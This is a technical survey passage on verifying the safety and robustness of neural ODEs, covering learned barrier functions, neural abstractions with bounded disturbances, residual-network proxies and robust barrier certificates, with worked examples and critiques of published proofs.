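Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE With Learning-Based Barrier Function*, return to classifiers whose input sets the initial state. A matrix W turns the final state x(T) into one score per label, and their barrier is the margin of the correct label over its best rival:

h(x) = (Wx)_y − max over j ≠ y of (Wx)_j.

The network learns this barrier by learning W, which is also its last layer. Training combines the usual classification loss with penalties for perturbed images that end with a small margin, for violations of ḣ ≥ −h, and for margins that change quickly. Yang and colleagues compute these penalties on random perturbations and perturbations from an attack algorithm.

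Their first theorem is that if ḣ ≥ −α(h) holds for all perturbations of an image, then every perturbed run reaches the correct label after some finite time and keeps it. This does not follow as stated. With α(h) = h, the margin h(t) = −e^(−t) satisfies the inequality but rises towards zero without ever reaching it. Training penalises violations of a stronger condition, ḣ ≥ −h + ε₂ with a small positive ε₂. If that condition holds, the margin turns positive after a time of at most ln(1 + |h(0)|/ε₂). But the classifier's label is the one at the fixed time T, which may be earlier. The condition must also hold after T, where training never tests it.

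Yang and colleagues report that their model was more accurate under several attacks than the neural ODE baselines on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The barrier penalties alone, without perturbed training images, improved robustness on MNIST by up to 15 per cent. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89.68 to 89.16 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.36 to 82.68 per cent on FashionMNIST, where ordinary adversarial training lowered it by about as much.

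### The wait-and-judge bound

Yang and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for new images from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose that n images produce a network, and that some r of them would have produced the same network on their own. If r is small, the network can't have adapted itself closely to the other images, so its success on them says something about new ones. The number r becomes known only after training, hence the name "wait-and-judge". With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training images, the share of new images that meet the robustness conditions is at least the share of training images that meet the sampled version, minus

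κ(r) = 1 − (β / (n · C(n, r)))^(1/(n−r)),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r images out of n.

For 2,000 MNIST images and 99 per cent confidence, the reported lower bounds range from 60.70 per cent, for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, to 53.44 per cent, for changes of up to 0.05. The formula gives both figures if r is the number of training images that fail the sampled conditions, and r is 191 in the first case and 241 in the second. On that reading, about 90 per cent of the training images passed in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, and subtracting κ lowers these figures by about 30 and 35 points.

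Two assumptions matter most. One is that an image which passes on the sampled perturbations, with some margin, passes on all perturbations. Yang and colleagues suggest that large enough margins can ensure this, but they don't prove it for their networks, and a certificate is supposed to provide that proof.

The other assumption is that training without the images that passed would produce the same network. This kind of assumption holds for a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends on only a few training points, because removing the others doesn't change the boundary. It is unlikely to hold for a neural ODE, because the usual classification loss continues to affect the weights even when an image passes every robustness condition. If the network depends on nearly all the images, r is close to n and the bound drops to zero.

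A developer could avoid the second assumption by setting some images aside for testing. If 90 per cent of 2,000 such images passed, a standard binomial calculation would put the true share above 88 per cent with the same confidence. The first assumption would still be needed unless a sound verifier replaced the sampled perturbations.

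## Proving safety through a simpler model

All the methods so far analyse the original vector field f directly. We can instead verify a simpler model and transfer the result to the original. Because the two models never behave identically, the proof needs a bound on the difference between them and a verifier that accounts for it.

### A network plus a disturbance

Abate and colleagues start from a nonlinear system, not necessarily a neural one, on a bounded region X. They train a ReLU network N to imitate its vector field f, then prove that the two differ by at most ε at every state:

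‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for all x in X.

Their neural abstraction of the system is the equation

dx/dt = N(x) + d, ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

in which the disturbance d can take any value within the bound and change from moment to moment. If the original system already has a disturbance of size up to δ, the network must stay within ε − δ of f.

For the small example, take X to be the square from −0.9 to 0.9 in both coordinates, and replace tanh by

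g(z) = 0.95z − 0.35 ReLU(z − 0.5) + 0.35 ReLU(−z − 0.5).

This is a line of slope 0.95 that flattens to a slope of 0.6 beyond ±0.5. On the square, g differs from tanh by at most 0.0129. Both tanh terms have a coefficient of 0.5, so a disturbance of 0.0065 in each component is enough:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5 g(x₂) + d₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.5 g(x₁) + d₂.

### Why safety carries over and danger does not

Let x(t) be a trajectory of the original system dx/dt = f(x) that stays in X, and define d(t) = f(x(t)) − N(x(t)), whose norm is at most ε. Then dx/dt = N(x(t)) + d(t), so x(t) is also a trajectory of the abstract model, with d(t) as the disturbance. Therefore, if no abstract trajectory reaches the unsafe set, no original trajectory that stays in X does either.

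The argument covers a trajectory only while it stays in X, where the error bound holds. In the example, the abstract model's velocity dx₁/dt on the right edge of the square is at most −0.9 + 0.5 g(0.9) + 0.0065, or about −0.54. By symmetry, trajectories also move inwards on the other three edges. The square is therefore forward invariant for the abstract model. It contains the initial box and no unsafe state, so both models are safe at all times.

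The converse fails because an unsafe abstract trajectory may depend on a disturbance that the original system never produces. Suppose x₁ had to be below 0.005 at time 20. Every trajectory of the original system is within a millionth of the origin by then. But under a constant disturbance d₁ = 0.0065, the abstract model settles at x₁ ≈ 0.0053 and violates the requirement. The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and after a failure the user can try again with a more accurate network.

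The proof doesn't require f to be Lipschitz, or even that each initial state has only one trajectory. One of the benchmarks of Abate and colleagues is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = √x₁.

A solution that starts at the origin can stay there forever or leave along x₁ = t⁴/144. A neural abstraction includes both solutions.

### Training the network and proving the bound

Abate and colleagues find N with the same kind of loop between learner and verifier that FOSSIL uses for barrier certificates. The learner reduces the difference between N and f on states sampled uniformly from X, and the solver dReal searches all of X for a state where the difference exceeds the bound.

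The user can fix the target error in advance. Otherwise the program sets it to the largest error on the samples plus a margin, which makes the proof more likely to succeed. If f is continuous on a closed, bounded region, universal approximation theorems guarantee that a network meeting any given positive target error exists. Gradient descent may still fail to find it, and the solver may not finish.

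### From neurons to modes

The abstract model still needs a verifier, and the tools for neural ODEs did not accept a disturbance. Abate and colleagues therefore turn the network into a hybrid automaton. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing on its input, or inactive, with output zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is an affine function. With one hidden layer, for example,

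N(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the weights and biases, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The states that produce a given activation pattern form a convex polyhedron. Each nonempty polyhedron becomes a mode of the automaton, with an equation of the form dx/dt = Ax + b + d.

The automaton needs a switch between two modes if their polyhedra share a face and the flow crosses it. To save time, Abate and colleagues allow a switch whenever two polyhedra share at least a corner. The extra switches don't affect soundness, because the automaton still has every switch it needs.

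In the example, the initial box lies in the mode with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, where

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.3x₁ − 0.0875 + d₂.

Between about time 0.15 and time 0.5, the set crosses into the central mode, where

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.475x₁ + d₂.

In both modes, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.475x₂ + d₁. Within each mode, the equation is affine with a disturbance, a case that SpaceEx, the tool Abate and colleagues use, handles efficiently. The remaining difficulty comes from the number of modes and from the boundaries between them, because different parts of the reachable set cross at different times.

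A network with H hidden neurons has 2^H activation patterns, and deciding whether a pattern's polyhedron is empty takes a linear program. The example has four ReLU neurons and 16 patterns, but only nine modes, because no coordinate can be both above 0.5 and below −0.5. Abate and colleagues used 26 neurons for a model of a jet engine, which gives about 67 million patterns, but the automaton had only eight modes.

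To avoid checking every activation pattern, the algorithm searches a tree, taking one neuron at a time. At each branch, it keeps the polyhedron left by the choices so far and solves two linear programs to see whether the next neuron can be active there and whether it can be inactive. If only one state is possible, the algorithm fixes the neuron in that state and moves on. If both are possible, the branch splits in two.

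Every surviving branch leads to at least one mode, so a network with M modes needs at most 2HM linear programs. For the jet engine, that means at most 416 programs instead of 67 million. The tree search saves nothing on the small example, where it solves 24 programs to check 16 patterns. It also can't help if the network has a huge number of modes, and the number of modes tends to grow quickly with the dimension.

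### Six benchmarks against Flow*

Abate and colleagues compared this procedure with Flow*, which applies Taylor models to the original equations. The task was to prove safety over horizons of 1 to 2 time units.

| System | States | Hidden neurons | Modes | Flow* | Neural abstraction | Certifying the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 26 | 8 | 1.3 s | 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 62 s | 219 s | 177 s |
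| Exponential | 2 | 28 | 12 | blew up (1,034 s) | 308 s | 278 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | no result | 49 s | 0.001 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | no result | 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 22 | 32 | no result | 59 s | 15 s |

The abstraction led to a proof in all six cases. It was about 165 times slower than Flow* on the jet engine and more than three times slower on the steam governor, though Abate and colleagues call the two methods' performance on Lipschitz models comparable. The abstraction did better than Flow* on the exponential system, whose vector field contains the sine of an exponential of a cubic. Flow*'s error on that system blew up before the end of the time horizon, even with Taylor models of order 30.

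The abstraction method's clearest advantage is on systems that are not Lipschitz. The paper's text lists two that Flow* could not handle, but its results table contains three. The third is the water tank, dx/dt = 1.5 − √x, whose initial interval includes x = 0, where the slope of the square root is infinite. Flow* builds its Taylor models from derivatives, so it fails when a derivative is unbounded, whereas the abstraction method needs only the values of f. Abate and colleagues add that Ariadne, another reachability tool, also fails on roots at zero, but because of numerical instability.

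On the first three systems, proving the error bound took 80 to 90 per cent of the time. For the steam governor, computing the reachable sets of the finished abstraction took 0.5 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for Flow* on the original system. The error bound doesn't depend on the initial or unsafe set, so a user with several safety questions about the same region could reuse the abstraction. On these figures, it would take less total time than Flow* from the fourth question onward. For the jet engine, it would never save time, because computing the reachable sets alone took 1.8 seconds, longer than the whole run of Flow*.

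An older way to build such an automaton is to cut the region into a mesh of equal simplices and interpolate f linearly on each. Abate and colleagues compared the error bounds of this method with those of neural networks, using ten runs per network. On the jet engine, a mesh with 32 pieces had an error bound of 0.33, while networks with an average of 27 pieces had an average bound of 0.077. For the exponential system, the corresponding bounds were 3.44 for the mesh with 32 pieces and 0.19 for the networks with 30.

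Part of this gap comes from the different methods used to bound the error. The mesh bounds follow from a general formula based on second derivatives and the size of the simplices, whereas an SMT solver checked the actual error of each network. Checking the mesh in the same way might have given much smaller bounds. Training also fails sometimes. With ten neurons, half of the runs on the exponential system did not reach an error of 0.5 within 300 seconds.

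### Coarser and finer templates

The same three researchers returned to the question of what shape N should have in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*. Besides the piecewise affine networks that ReLU neurons produce, they tried two other templates:

- A piecewise constant network has step functions in its last hidden layer, so the velocity is constant in each mode. The slope of a step function is zero almost everywhere, which rules out gradient descent. The researchers trained these networks with particle swarm optimisation and analysed them with PHAVer, a tool for automata with constant velocities.
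- A network of sigmoid neurons has a single mode with smooth nonlinear dynamics, which Flow* can analyse. It can stand in for a non-Lipschitz system that Flow* could not handle directly.

They measured how long it took to build each abstraction and compute its reachable sets over one unit of time, but did not check safety. The table gives averages over up to ten runs. The error is the sum of the bounds for all components of the velocity.

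| System | Template | Error | Modes | Total time | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 (2 states) | constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 s | 16 s |
| | affine | 0.12 | 24 | 86 s | 4.4 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 368 s | 266 s |
| Water tank (4 states) | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 232 s | 16 s |
| | affine | 0.80 | 8 | 21 s | 0.13 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 133 s | 30 s |
| Water tank (6 states) | affine | 1.30 | 16 | 426 s | 0.26 s |
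| Neural ODE (2 states) | constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 s | 1.6 s |
| | affine | 0.20 | 6 | 18 s | 0.04 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 127 s | 77 s |

The sigmoid networks were at least as accurate as the others on every system and needed fewer neurons, but Flow* took much longer to analyse them. The piecewise constant abstractions were the fastest to analyse on the one-dimensional water tank and, narrowly, on Non-Lipschitz 1. On the other two-dimensional systems, PHAVer took longer to analyse them than SpaceEx did with the affine template, so the results only partly support the paper's claim that they are generally the fastest in low dimensions. A large error spreads the reachable set across more modes, which uses up the time that the simpler equations save. The constant templates took less time overall on the three smallest non-Lipschitz systems because they trained faster.

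The larger water tanks were meant to show that the method extends to higher dimensions, but their only nonlinear term is the square root of one variable. An error of 1.30 over six components averages about 0.22 each, and the region is only one unit wide in each direction, so the computed sets must be loose.

The researchers also tightened abstractions by using the solver to prove a smaller error bound for each mode, because the original bound ε has to hold in the worst part of the region and is larger than necessary elsewhere. On Non-Lipschitz 2 with the affine template, this cut the average error from 0.14 to 0.07 and added only two seconds to the certification. SpaceEx finished in six of ten runs instead of three. The main experiments ran four attempts in parallel and counted the first to succeed, so most failed runs don't show up in their results.

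The last system in the table is itself a neural ODE, with three hidden layers of tanh neurons trained on data from a two-dimensional model. Flow* needed 205 seconds to analyse it directly with the same settings. The slowest sigmoid abstraction took 138 seconds from start to finish, and the affine ones averaged 18 seconds. A trained network often has more neurons than its behaviour requires, so replacing it with a smaller one can be worthwhile. The paper says the abstractions give coarser results but doesn't report how much larger the sets are. It also leaves out NNVODE because that tool can't handle the disturbance in an abstraction. But the original neural ODE has no disturbance, so NNVODE could have provided a second direct result.

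### Proving the error bound without nonlinear arithmetic

The SMT solver is the main bottleneck because it has to reason about the nonlinear function f and all the neurons of N together. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) separates these two tasks. It covers the region with boxes and, on each box, encloses each component of f between two linear functions. These functions come from the linear approximation of f at the box's centre plus a bound on the remainder, both of which zonotope methods also use within a time step.

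A network verifier called Marabou then searches the box for a state where N_j(x) is at least ε below the upper linear function or at least ε above the lower one. If no such state exists, N is within ε of f on the whole box. If Marabou finds one, the program computes f there. If the true difference exceeds ε, the network fails. Otherwise, the linear bounds were too loose, and the program splits the box. It also splits a box without calling Marabou if the remainder alone is wider than ε. Different boxes can be checked in parallel, and each can have its own ε.

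Taylor bounds need derivatives, so they fail for √x at zero, but the method works with any linear bounds. For example, on an interval from 0 to w, the straight line between the ends of the curve lies below √x, and a tangent at an interior point lies above it.

Mathiesen and colleagues report that they can handle systems with up to seven dimensions and considerably larger networks than earlier methods could. They also apply the check to network compression, where it proves a bound on the distance between a small network and a large one. If the large network is the vector field of a neural ODE, the small network and its error bound form a neural abstraction of it. The check can also prove an error bound for a network that learns Koopman coordinates and predicts points along a trajectory.

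An abstraction can also be a finite graph instead of a differential equation. *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (2024) divides the region where a neural model operates into cells and uses reachability analysis to find which cells the model can move to from each cell. These cells and transitions form the graph, and checking safety means searching it for a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one. The aim is to avoid computationally intensive verification while the system is running and to make the network's behaviour easier to understand.

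### A residual network in place of a neural ODE

Neural abstractions keep continuous time and simplify the vector field. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, keep the vector field and remove the continuous time. They compare the state of a neural ODE at time 1 with the output of a residual network that has a single block,

y = u + f(u),

where u is the common input. This network takes one Euler step of length 1. Each model can then serve as a proxy for verifying the other, provided that one can bound the difference between φ(1, u) and y.

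The difference follows from a Taylor expansion in time. The trajectory starts at x(0) = u with velocity f(u). By the chain rule, its acceleration is

d²x/dt² = J(x) f(x),

where J is the Jacobian of f. If x is a single number, Taylor's theorem with the Lagrange remainder gives

φ(1, u) = u + f(u) + ½ J(x(t*)) f(x(t*))

for some unknown time t* between 0 and 1. The last term is the error of the residual network. Since t* is unknown, Sayed and colleagues enclose the reachtube of the neural ODE from time 0 to time 1 and bound ½J(x)f(x) for every state in it.

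### Why one intermediate time is not enough

Sayed and colleagues state this formula for vectors, with one t* for all components. That is not valid in general, because each component may need its own intermediate time. For example, the rotation dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁, starting from (1, 0), reaches (cos 1, sin 1) at time 1, while the residual network gives (1, 1). The error is about (−0.460, −0.159), with length 0.486. But ½J(x)f(x) has length exactly 0.5 at every time on this trajectory, so no single t* gives the right error.

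The integral form of the remainder does hold for vectors:

φ(1, u) − u − f(u) = ∫₀¹ (1 − s) J(x(s)) f(x(s)) ds.

The weights 1 − s integrate to ½, so the integral is a weighted average of the vectors ½J(x(s))f(x(s)) along the trajectory. A closed convex set that contains ½J(x)f(x) for every state x in the reachtube also contains any weighted average of these vectors, so it contains the error. In the rotation example, the vectors lie on an arc of a circle, and the error lies just inside the circle.

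The repair applies to the published experiment because Sayed and colleagues use a convex set of errors. They compute a separate zonotope of errors for each part of the reachtube, then enclose the union of these zonotopes in a box. Without the box, the union need not be convex and might miss the true error.

### Moving the proof in either direction

Let E be the box that contains the errors. Adding every error in E to every possible output of the residual network gives an enclosure for the neural ODE:

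R_ODE ⊆ R_ResNet + E,

where R_ODE and R_ResNet are the sets of outputs of the two models and the plus sign is a Minkowski sum. In the other direction the error changes sign:

R_ResNet ⊆ R_ODE + (−E),

where −E contains the negatives of all errors in E. Subtracting E as a set would be a different operation and would not give an enclosure. In both formulas, the verifier can replace the output set on the right by an enclosure of it. If the sum lies in the safe set, the model on the left is safe, and otherwise the result is "unknown".

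The guarantee covers only the output at time 1, because a network with one block has no earlier states to compare. It also requires that f not depend on time. Sayed and colleagues consider smooth activations and leave ReLU and networks with several blocks for later work. Sayed also plans to extend the approach to recurrent and convolutional networks.

The transfer is presented as a way to verify one model by running verification tools only on the other. But the algorithm starts by enclosing the neural ODE's reachtube from time 0 to time 1. If the neural ODE is the model to be verified, the last part of that tube already encloses its output, and a user could compare this set with the safe set directly. Verifying the residual network instead could help only if the tube is too loose to prove safety but still good enough to bound the error. Transferring a proof from the neural ODE to the residual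 network avoids this circularity, but the residual network is an ordinary feed-forward network, which existing verifiers can usually handle directly.

### The experiment behind "16 million times"

Sayed and colleagues tested the method on the five-dimensional fixed-point attractor, using CORA to compute the reachtube and the error sets. The requirement was that x₁ lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.85 at time 1. It applied only to the final state, since some initial states had x₂ as high as 0.88. The method proved the requirement in both directions. Some sampled outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the set computed for the residual network, so the error bound was needed to extend the verdict to the neural ODE.

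The largest error in any coordinate was at most 0.064. Sayed and colleagues compared their box with an earlier bound, which they adapted to their setting. It multiplies the largest error by

(e^L − 1)/L,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of f, here 3.62. The factor is about 10, so the earlier method allows an error of up to 0.64 in either direction in every coordinate. That makes an interval 1.28 wide, which could never fit into a safe interval of width 0.4.

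The paper states that the earlier error set has about 16 million times the volume of the new one. Sayed's summary of his doctoral project repeats the number but omits that it refers to volume. In five dimensions, this ratio corresponds to an average factor of about 28 in width. A factor of ten in each dimension accounts for a factor of 100,000 in volume. The remaining factor of 160 arises because the earlier bound uses the same width for all coordinates, while the new box is narrower in coordinates where the error is smaller.

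The comparison also favours the new method. The factor (e^L − 1)/L has the same form as in the standard error bound for Euler's method, where it accounts for the growth of early errors in later steps. A network with one block has no earlier steps, so the factor is unnecessary. Without it, the new box would be smaller by a factor of 160 in volume, or less than 3 in average width.

### The small example through a residual network

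In the small example, the terms −x₁ and −x₂ cancel the input, and the residual network becomes

y₁ = 0.5 tanh(u₂), y₂ = −0.5 tanh(u₁).

One Euler step sends the centre of the initial box to (0, −0.30), while the neural ODE takes it to about (0.23, −0.12). The Euler step overshoots because it keeps the initial velocity for the whole unit of time, although the true motion slows down.

A crude bound on the error uses only norms. The distance from the origin never increases along a trajectory, so it stays below √0.65, or 0.806, the distance of the farthest corner of the box. The Jacobian has a norm of at most 1.5. Since f is zero at the origin, the speed is at most 1.5 · 0.806, or 1.21. The error is therefore at most

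½ · 1.5 · 1.21 ≈ 0.91.

For inputs in the box, y₁ is at most 0.5 tanh(0.1), or about 0.05. Together these bounds give x₁ ≤ 0.96 at time 1. Unsafe states begin at x₁ = 0.95, so the result is inconclusive.

Bounding the components separately is enough to prove safety at time 1. Up to that time, x₁ stays between 0.14 and 0.8 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.1. Over that range, interval arithmetic bounds the first component of ½J(x)f(x) by 0.53, so x₁ is at most 0.58 at time 1 and the system is safe.

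Neither calculation was necessary, because each relied on a fact that already proves safety for the whole interval, not just for time 1. The crude calculation used the fact that no trajectory gets farther than 0.806 from the origin, and the sharper one used x₁ ≤ 0.8.

A residual network with more, smaller steps follows the neural ODE more closely. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) estimates the gap between the two trajectories when all the blocks share the same weights. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) notes that higher-order schemes such as Runge–Kutta give tighter error bounds than Euler's method.

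With ten steps of length 0.1 in the example, the crude norms limit the new error in each step to ½ · 0.1² · 1.5 · 1.21, or about 0.009. Each step also multiplies distances by at most 0.95, so the total error stays below 0.08. The network's outputs lie within 0.49 of the origin, so x₁ < 0.49 + 0.08 = 0.57 at time 1. The proof now succeeds even with crude norms, but it relies on a ten-block network that the verifier built for the purpose. When a proof must be transferred to or from a one-block network that a developer has already trained, the step length is fixed at 1, so only a tighter bound on the remainder can help.

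## How direct verification and abstraction combine

A neural abstraction dx/dt = N(x) + d is itself a neural ODE with a disturbance d, so abstraction and direct verification can be two stages of one proof. In the first stage, one tool shows that N stays within ε of f on a region. In the second, another tool shows that no trajectory of the abstraction leaves the region or enters the unsafe set. Abate and colleagues point out that any verifier for neural ODEs with disturbances can carry out the second stage. They used a hybrid automaton only because the direct methods available in 2022 could not handle the disturbance.

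*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* suggests extending tools such as GoTube and NNV to handle the disturbance. The paper's experiments with sigmoid abstractions already analyse the equation directly using Flow*, which accepts bounded disturbances and needs no automaton. The lack of support for disturbances was therefore a limitation of the specialised tools for neural ODEs rather than of direct analysis in general.

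### Adding the disturbance to each method

The small example has a very simple abstraction on the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Replace tanh z by z. The difference is largest at z = ±1, where it is 0.238, and both tanh terms have a coefficient of 0.5, so the error is at most 0.12 per component:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + d₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.5x₁ + d₂,

with d₁ and d₂ between −0.12 and 0.12. Here N is a network without activation functions, and the model has a single mode.

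Zonotope methods need almost no change. Each time step already adds a box of linearisation errors, so the verifier only has to enlarge that box by 0.12 in every direction. This model is linear, so it has no linearisation error. At time 2 the enclosure extends about 0.15 on either side of its centre in x₁, with 0.02 coming from the initial box and 0.13 from the disturbance.

NNVODE couldn't have handled the original neural abstractions even with a disturbance option, because its zonotope analysis does not allow ReLU neurons inside a nonlinear block.

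Mixed monotonicity had a version with disturbances before neural abstractions existed. Meyer, Devonport and Arcak (2019), in *TIRA*, presented a MATLAB library that takes an interval of initial states and an interval of input values, which may vary over time. A disturbance added to the velocity simply moves the corners of the box apart:

dl/dt = g(l, u) − ε, du/dt = g(u, l) + ε,

where g is a decomposition function of N and ε applies to every component. In the example, both widths of the box follow dw/dt = −0.5w + 0.24. At time 2 the box extends 0.19 either side of its centre.

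TIRA also includes a growth-bound method, which follows one central trajectory and bounds the distance of all others from it. It uses a matrix C whose diagonal entries are upper bounds on those of the Jacobian and whose other entries bound absolute values. If r is the vector of initial half-widths and p the vector of disturbance bounds, the half-widths at time t are at most

e^(Ct) r + ∫₀^t e^(Cs) p ds.

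This also gives 0.19 for the example. A third method in TIRA, sampled-data mixed monotonicity, is unsuitable here because it requires constant inputs. The error f(x) − N(x) changes as the state moves, so a proof that considers only constant disturbances does not cover the original system. Meyer and colleagues also neglect numerical integration error, so a strict proof would need to bound it.

TIRA assumes a differentiable vector field, but the framework that Jafarpour and colleagues developed for neural controllers also covers ReLU networks. It considers a plant dx/dt = f(x, u, w) with a controller u = N(x) and a disturbance w. If the plant is dx/dt = u + w, the closed loop is a neural abstraction. CROWN encloses N between two linear functions on a box. A linear function reaches its minimum on the box where each coordinate with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each coordinate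 with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. This gives velocities for the corners without listing activation patterns. A direct method for ReLU abstractions was therefore available in 2023, although Jafarpour and colleagues presented it as a tool for control loops.

Lagrangian methods are harder to adapt to disturbances. They bound how much the flow stretches the initial ball, but a disturbance can push two trajectories apart at any time, even if they start at the same point. These methods therefore need a stretching bound from every intermediate time to the end, which a contraction rate provides. In the linear model, distances shrink like exp(−t) and the vector (d₁, d₂) has length at most 0.17, so a ball around the undisturbed central trajectory contains all disturbed trajectories if its radius ρ follows dρ/dt = −ρ + 0.17. With ρ(0) = 0.141, the radius at time 2 is again about 0.17.

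Disturbances pose a more basic difficulty for the statistical methods SLR and GoTube. These methods sample starting points on a sphere, but a starting point no longer determines a trajectory when there is a disturbance. Also sampling random disturbances would not solve this, because a random disturbance almost never pushes in the most harmful direction the whole time, as the worst one does.

The table compares the enclosures at time 2. The first column of numbers repeats the results for the original equation.

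| Method | Original equation | Linear abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, half-width in x₁ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Mixed monotonicity, half-width in x₁ | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Contraction rate, radius | 0.032 | 0.17 |

All three methods still prove safety at time 2, since the centre is near x₁ = 0.05 and unsafe states begin at 0.95. But the abstraction error accounts for most of each enclosure's size, and a better set representation can't remove it. Suppose x₁ had to be below 0.1 at time 2. Zonotopes could prove this from the original equation, with a bound of about 0.07, but not from the abstraction, where x₁ can reach 0.2.

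### The robust barrier condition

Barrier certificates have a particularly simple version for abstractions. Suppose B is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative under the original system is

∇B · f = ∇B · N + ∇B · (f − N).

The last term is at most ε times the norm of ∇B. It is therefore enough that

∇B(x) · N(x) + ε‖∇B(x)‖ < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

This robust condition makes B an ordinary barrier certificate for f if the set where B ≤ 0 lies inside the region where the error bound holds. It also makes B a certificate for the abstract model, because ε‖∇B‖ is the largest contribution a permitted disturbance can make. Where the left-hand side is positive, some disturbance pushes the abstract model across the zero level.

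The right norm for ∇B depends on the norm in the error bound. If ε bounds the Euclidean norm of f − N, then ‖∇B‖ is also the Euclidean norm. Mathiesen and colleagues instead bound the largest absolute component of the error, so ‖∇B‖ must be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Using the Euclidean norm with their bound would be unsound because it could understate the effect of the disturbance, by a factor of up to √12 (about 3.5) in twelve dimensions.

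For the example, take B = x₁² + x₂² − r², whose zero level is a circle of radius r. The turning terms in N cancel, so the condition becomes

−2r² + 0.12 · 2(|x₁| + |x₂|) < 0.

On the circle, |x₁| + |x₂| is largest on the diagonals, where it equals √2·r. The condition therefore holds exactly when r > 0.12√2 ≈ 0.17. For r = 0.9, the left-hand side is at most −1.31. The disc of this radius contains the initial box and no unsafe state, so the abstraction proves that the original system is safe for all time.

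Discs with a radius below about 0.17 are not invariant for the abstract model. For example, with r = 0.1, the left-hand side on a diagonal is −0.02 + 0.034 = 0.014. Every disc is invariant for the original system, because the true Lie derivative is at most −1.5r². The original system settles at the origin, but the abstract model can drift around it because of the constant disturbance.

The worst-case approach predates neural certificates. Peruffo and colleagues cite 2007 work on it by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. Existing verifiers for neural barriers would need only small changes to check the robust condition. For example, the set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues has no disturbance term, but one could replace f by N and add the box of disturbances to its enclosure. This adds one generator per state variable. Under their product formula, the upper bound on the Lie derivative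 then rises by ε times the sum of the largest absolute values that the gradient zonotope allows for each component. A loss of zero would prove the robust condition.

### Certificates for perturbed dynamics

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, study the same problem in discrete time. A controlled system moves from x to f(x), and a perturbation can shift f(x) by up to δ. Whichever perturbation occurs, their certificate V has to fall by a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches a goal. This decrease condition proves both that the system avoids the unsafe set and that it eventually reaches the goal, so it has to hold at far more states than those on the zero level of a barrier.

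The paper's main theorem shows that if V has Lipschitz constant L and falls by at least m without perturbations, then it falls by at least m − Lδ under perturbations of size at most δ. The certificate therefore remains valid for any δ below m/L.

Wang and colleagues train for this in three ways:

- An attack algorithm searches for the worst perturbed state, and training penalises V if it does not fall enough there. The attack may miss the worst state, so this alone proves nothing.
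- Training demands an extra fall of Lδ at each sampled state, which covers all perturbations of the samples.
- Training limits the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. This product bounds L on the whole space, and a formal check of the ordinary conditions then implies the robust ones.

On an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, these methods raised the certified perturbation to as much as 4.6 times, and the success rate under strong perturbations to as much as 2.4 times, that of the baseline.

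In continuous time, a velocity error of ε shifts the state by about τε over a step of length τ. Dividing the theorem's margin by τ and letting τ go to zero gives −V̇ − Lε, the margin in the robust barrier condition with a global bound L in place of the local gradient. At a fixed step length, however, the proof does not cover the motion between steps, which must also be covered for a neural abstraction in continuous time.

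The segway certificate of Huang and colleagues, which covers a range of physical parameters, is closer to what an abstraction requires. Its condition holds separately at each moment, so the ellipsoid stays invariant even if the parameters vary during a run. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, instead certify dissipativity, a limit on how fast stored energy can grow in response to a disturbance. Their certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on matrix inequalities. The final check applies a branch-and-bound version of CROWN to the nonlinear system.

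If the error bound is statistical, both the bound and the safety guarantee hold only with a stated probability. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani et al., 2026) uses a neural ODE to learn the effect of disturbances, such as wind or a payload on an aerial vehicle, while the controller is running. Conformal prediction, which derives error bounds from past prediction errors, determines how cautious the controller is.

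### One global error or many local ones

The linear abstraction needs an allowance of 0.12 because its single error bound must hold even where |x₁| = 1 or |x₂| = 1, which no trajectory from the initial box reaches. The first linearisation in the zonotope section needed an allowance of only 0.002 on the initial box. Over the whole region the states move through during the first step, its error was at most 0.0056, about twenty times smaller than 0.12.

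That linearisation is a small abstraction. On the guessed box, the model

dx/dt = f(c) + A(x − c) + e

includes every trajectory of the original, just as N(x) + d does on the square. The check that the reachtube stays inside the guessed box corresponds to the check that trajectories stay inside the abstraction's region. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* acknowledges the connection in its discussion of related work, where it cites conservative linearisation as a use of error bounds that does not partition the state space.

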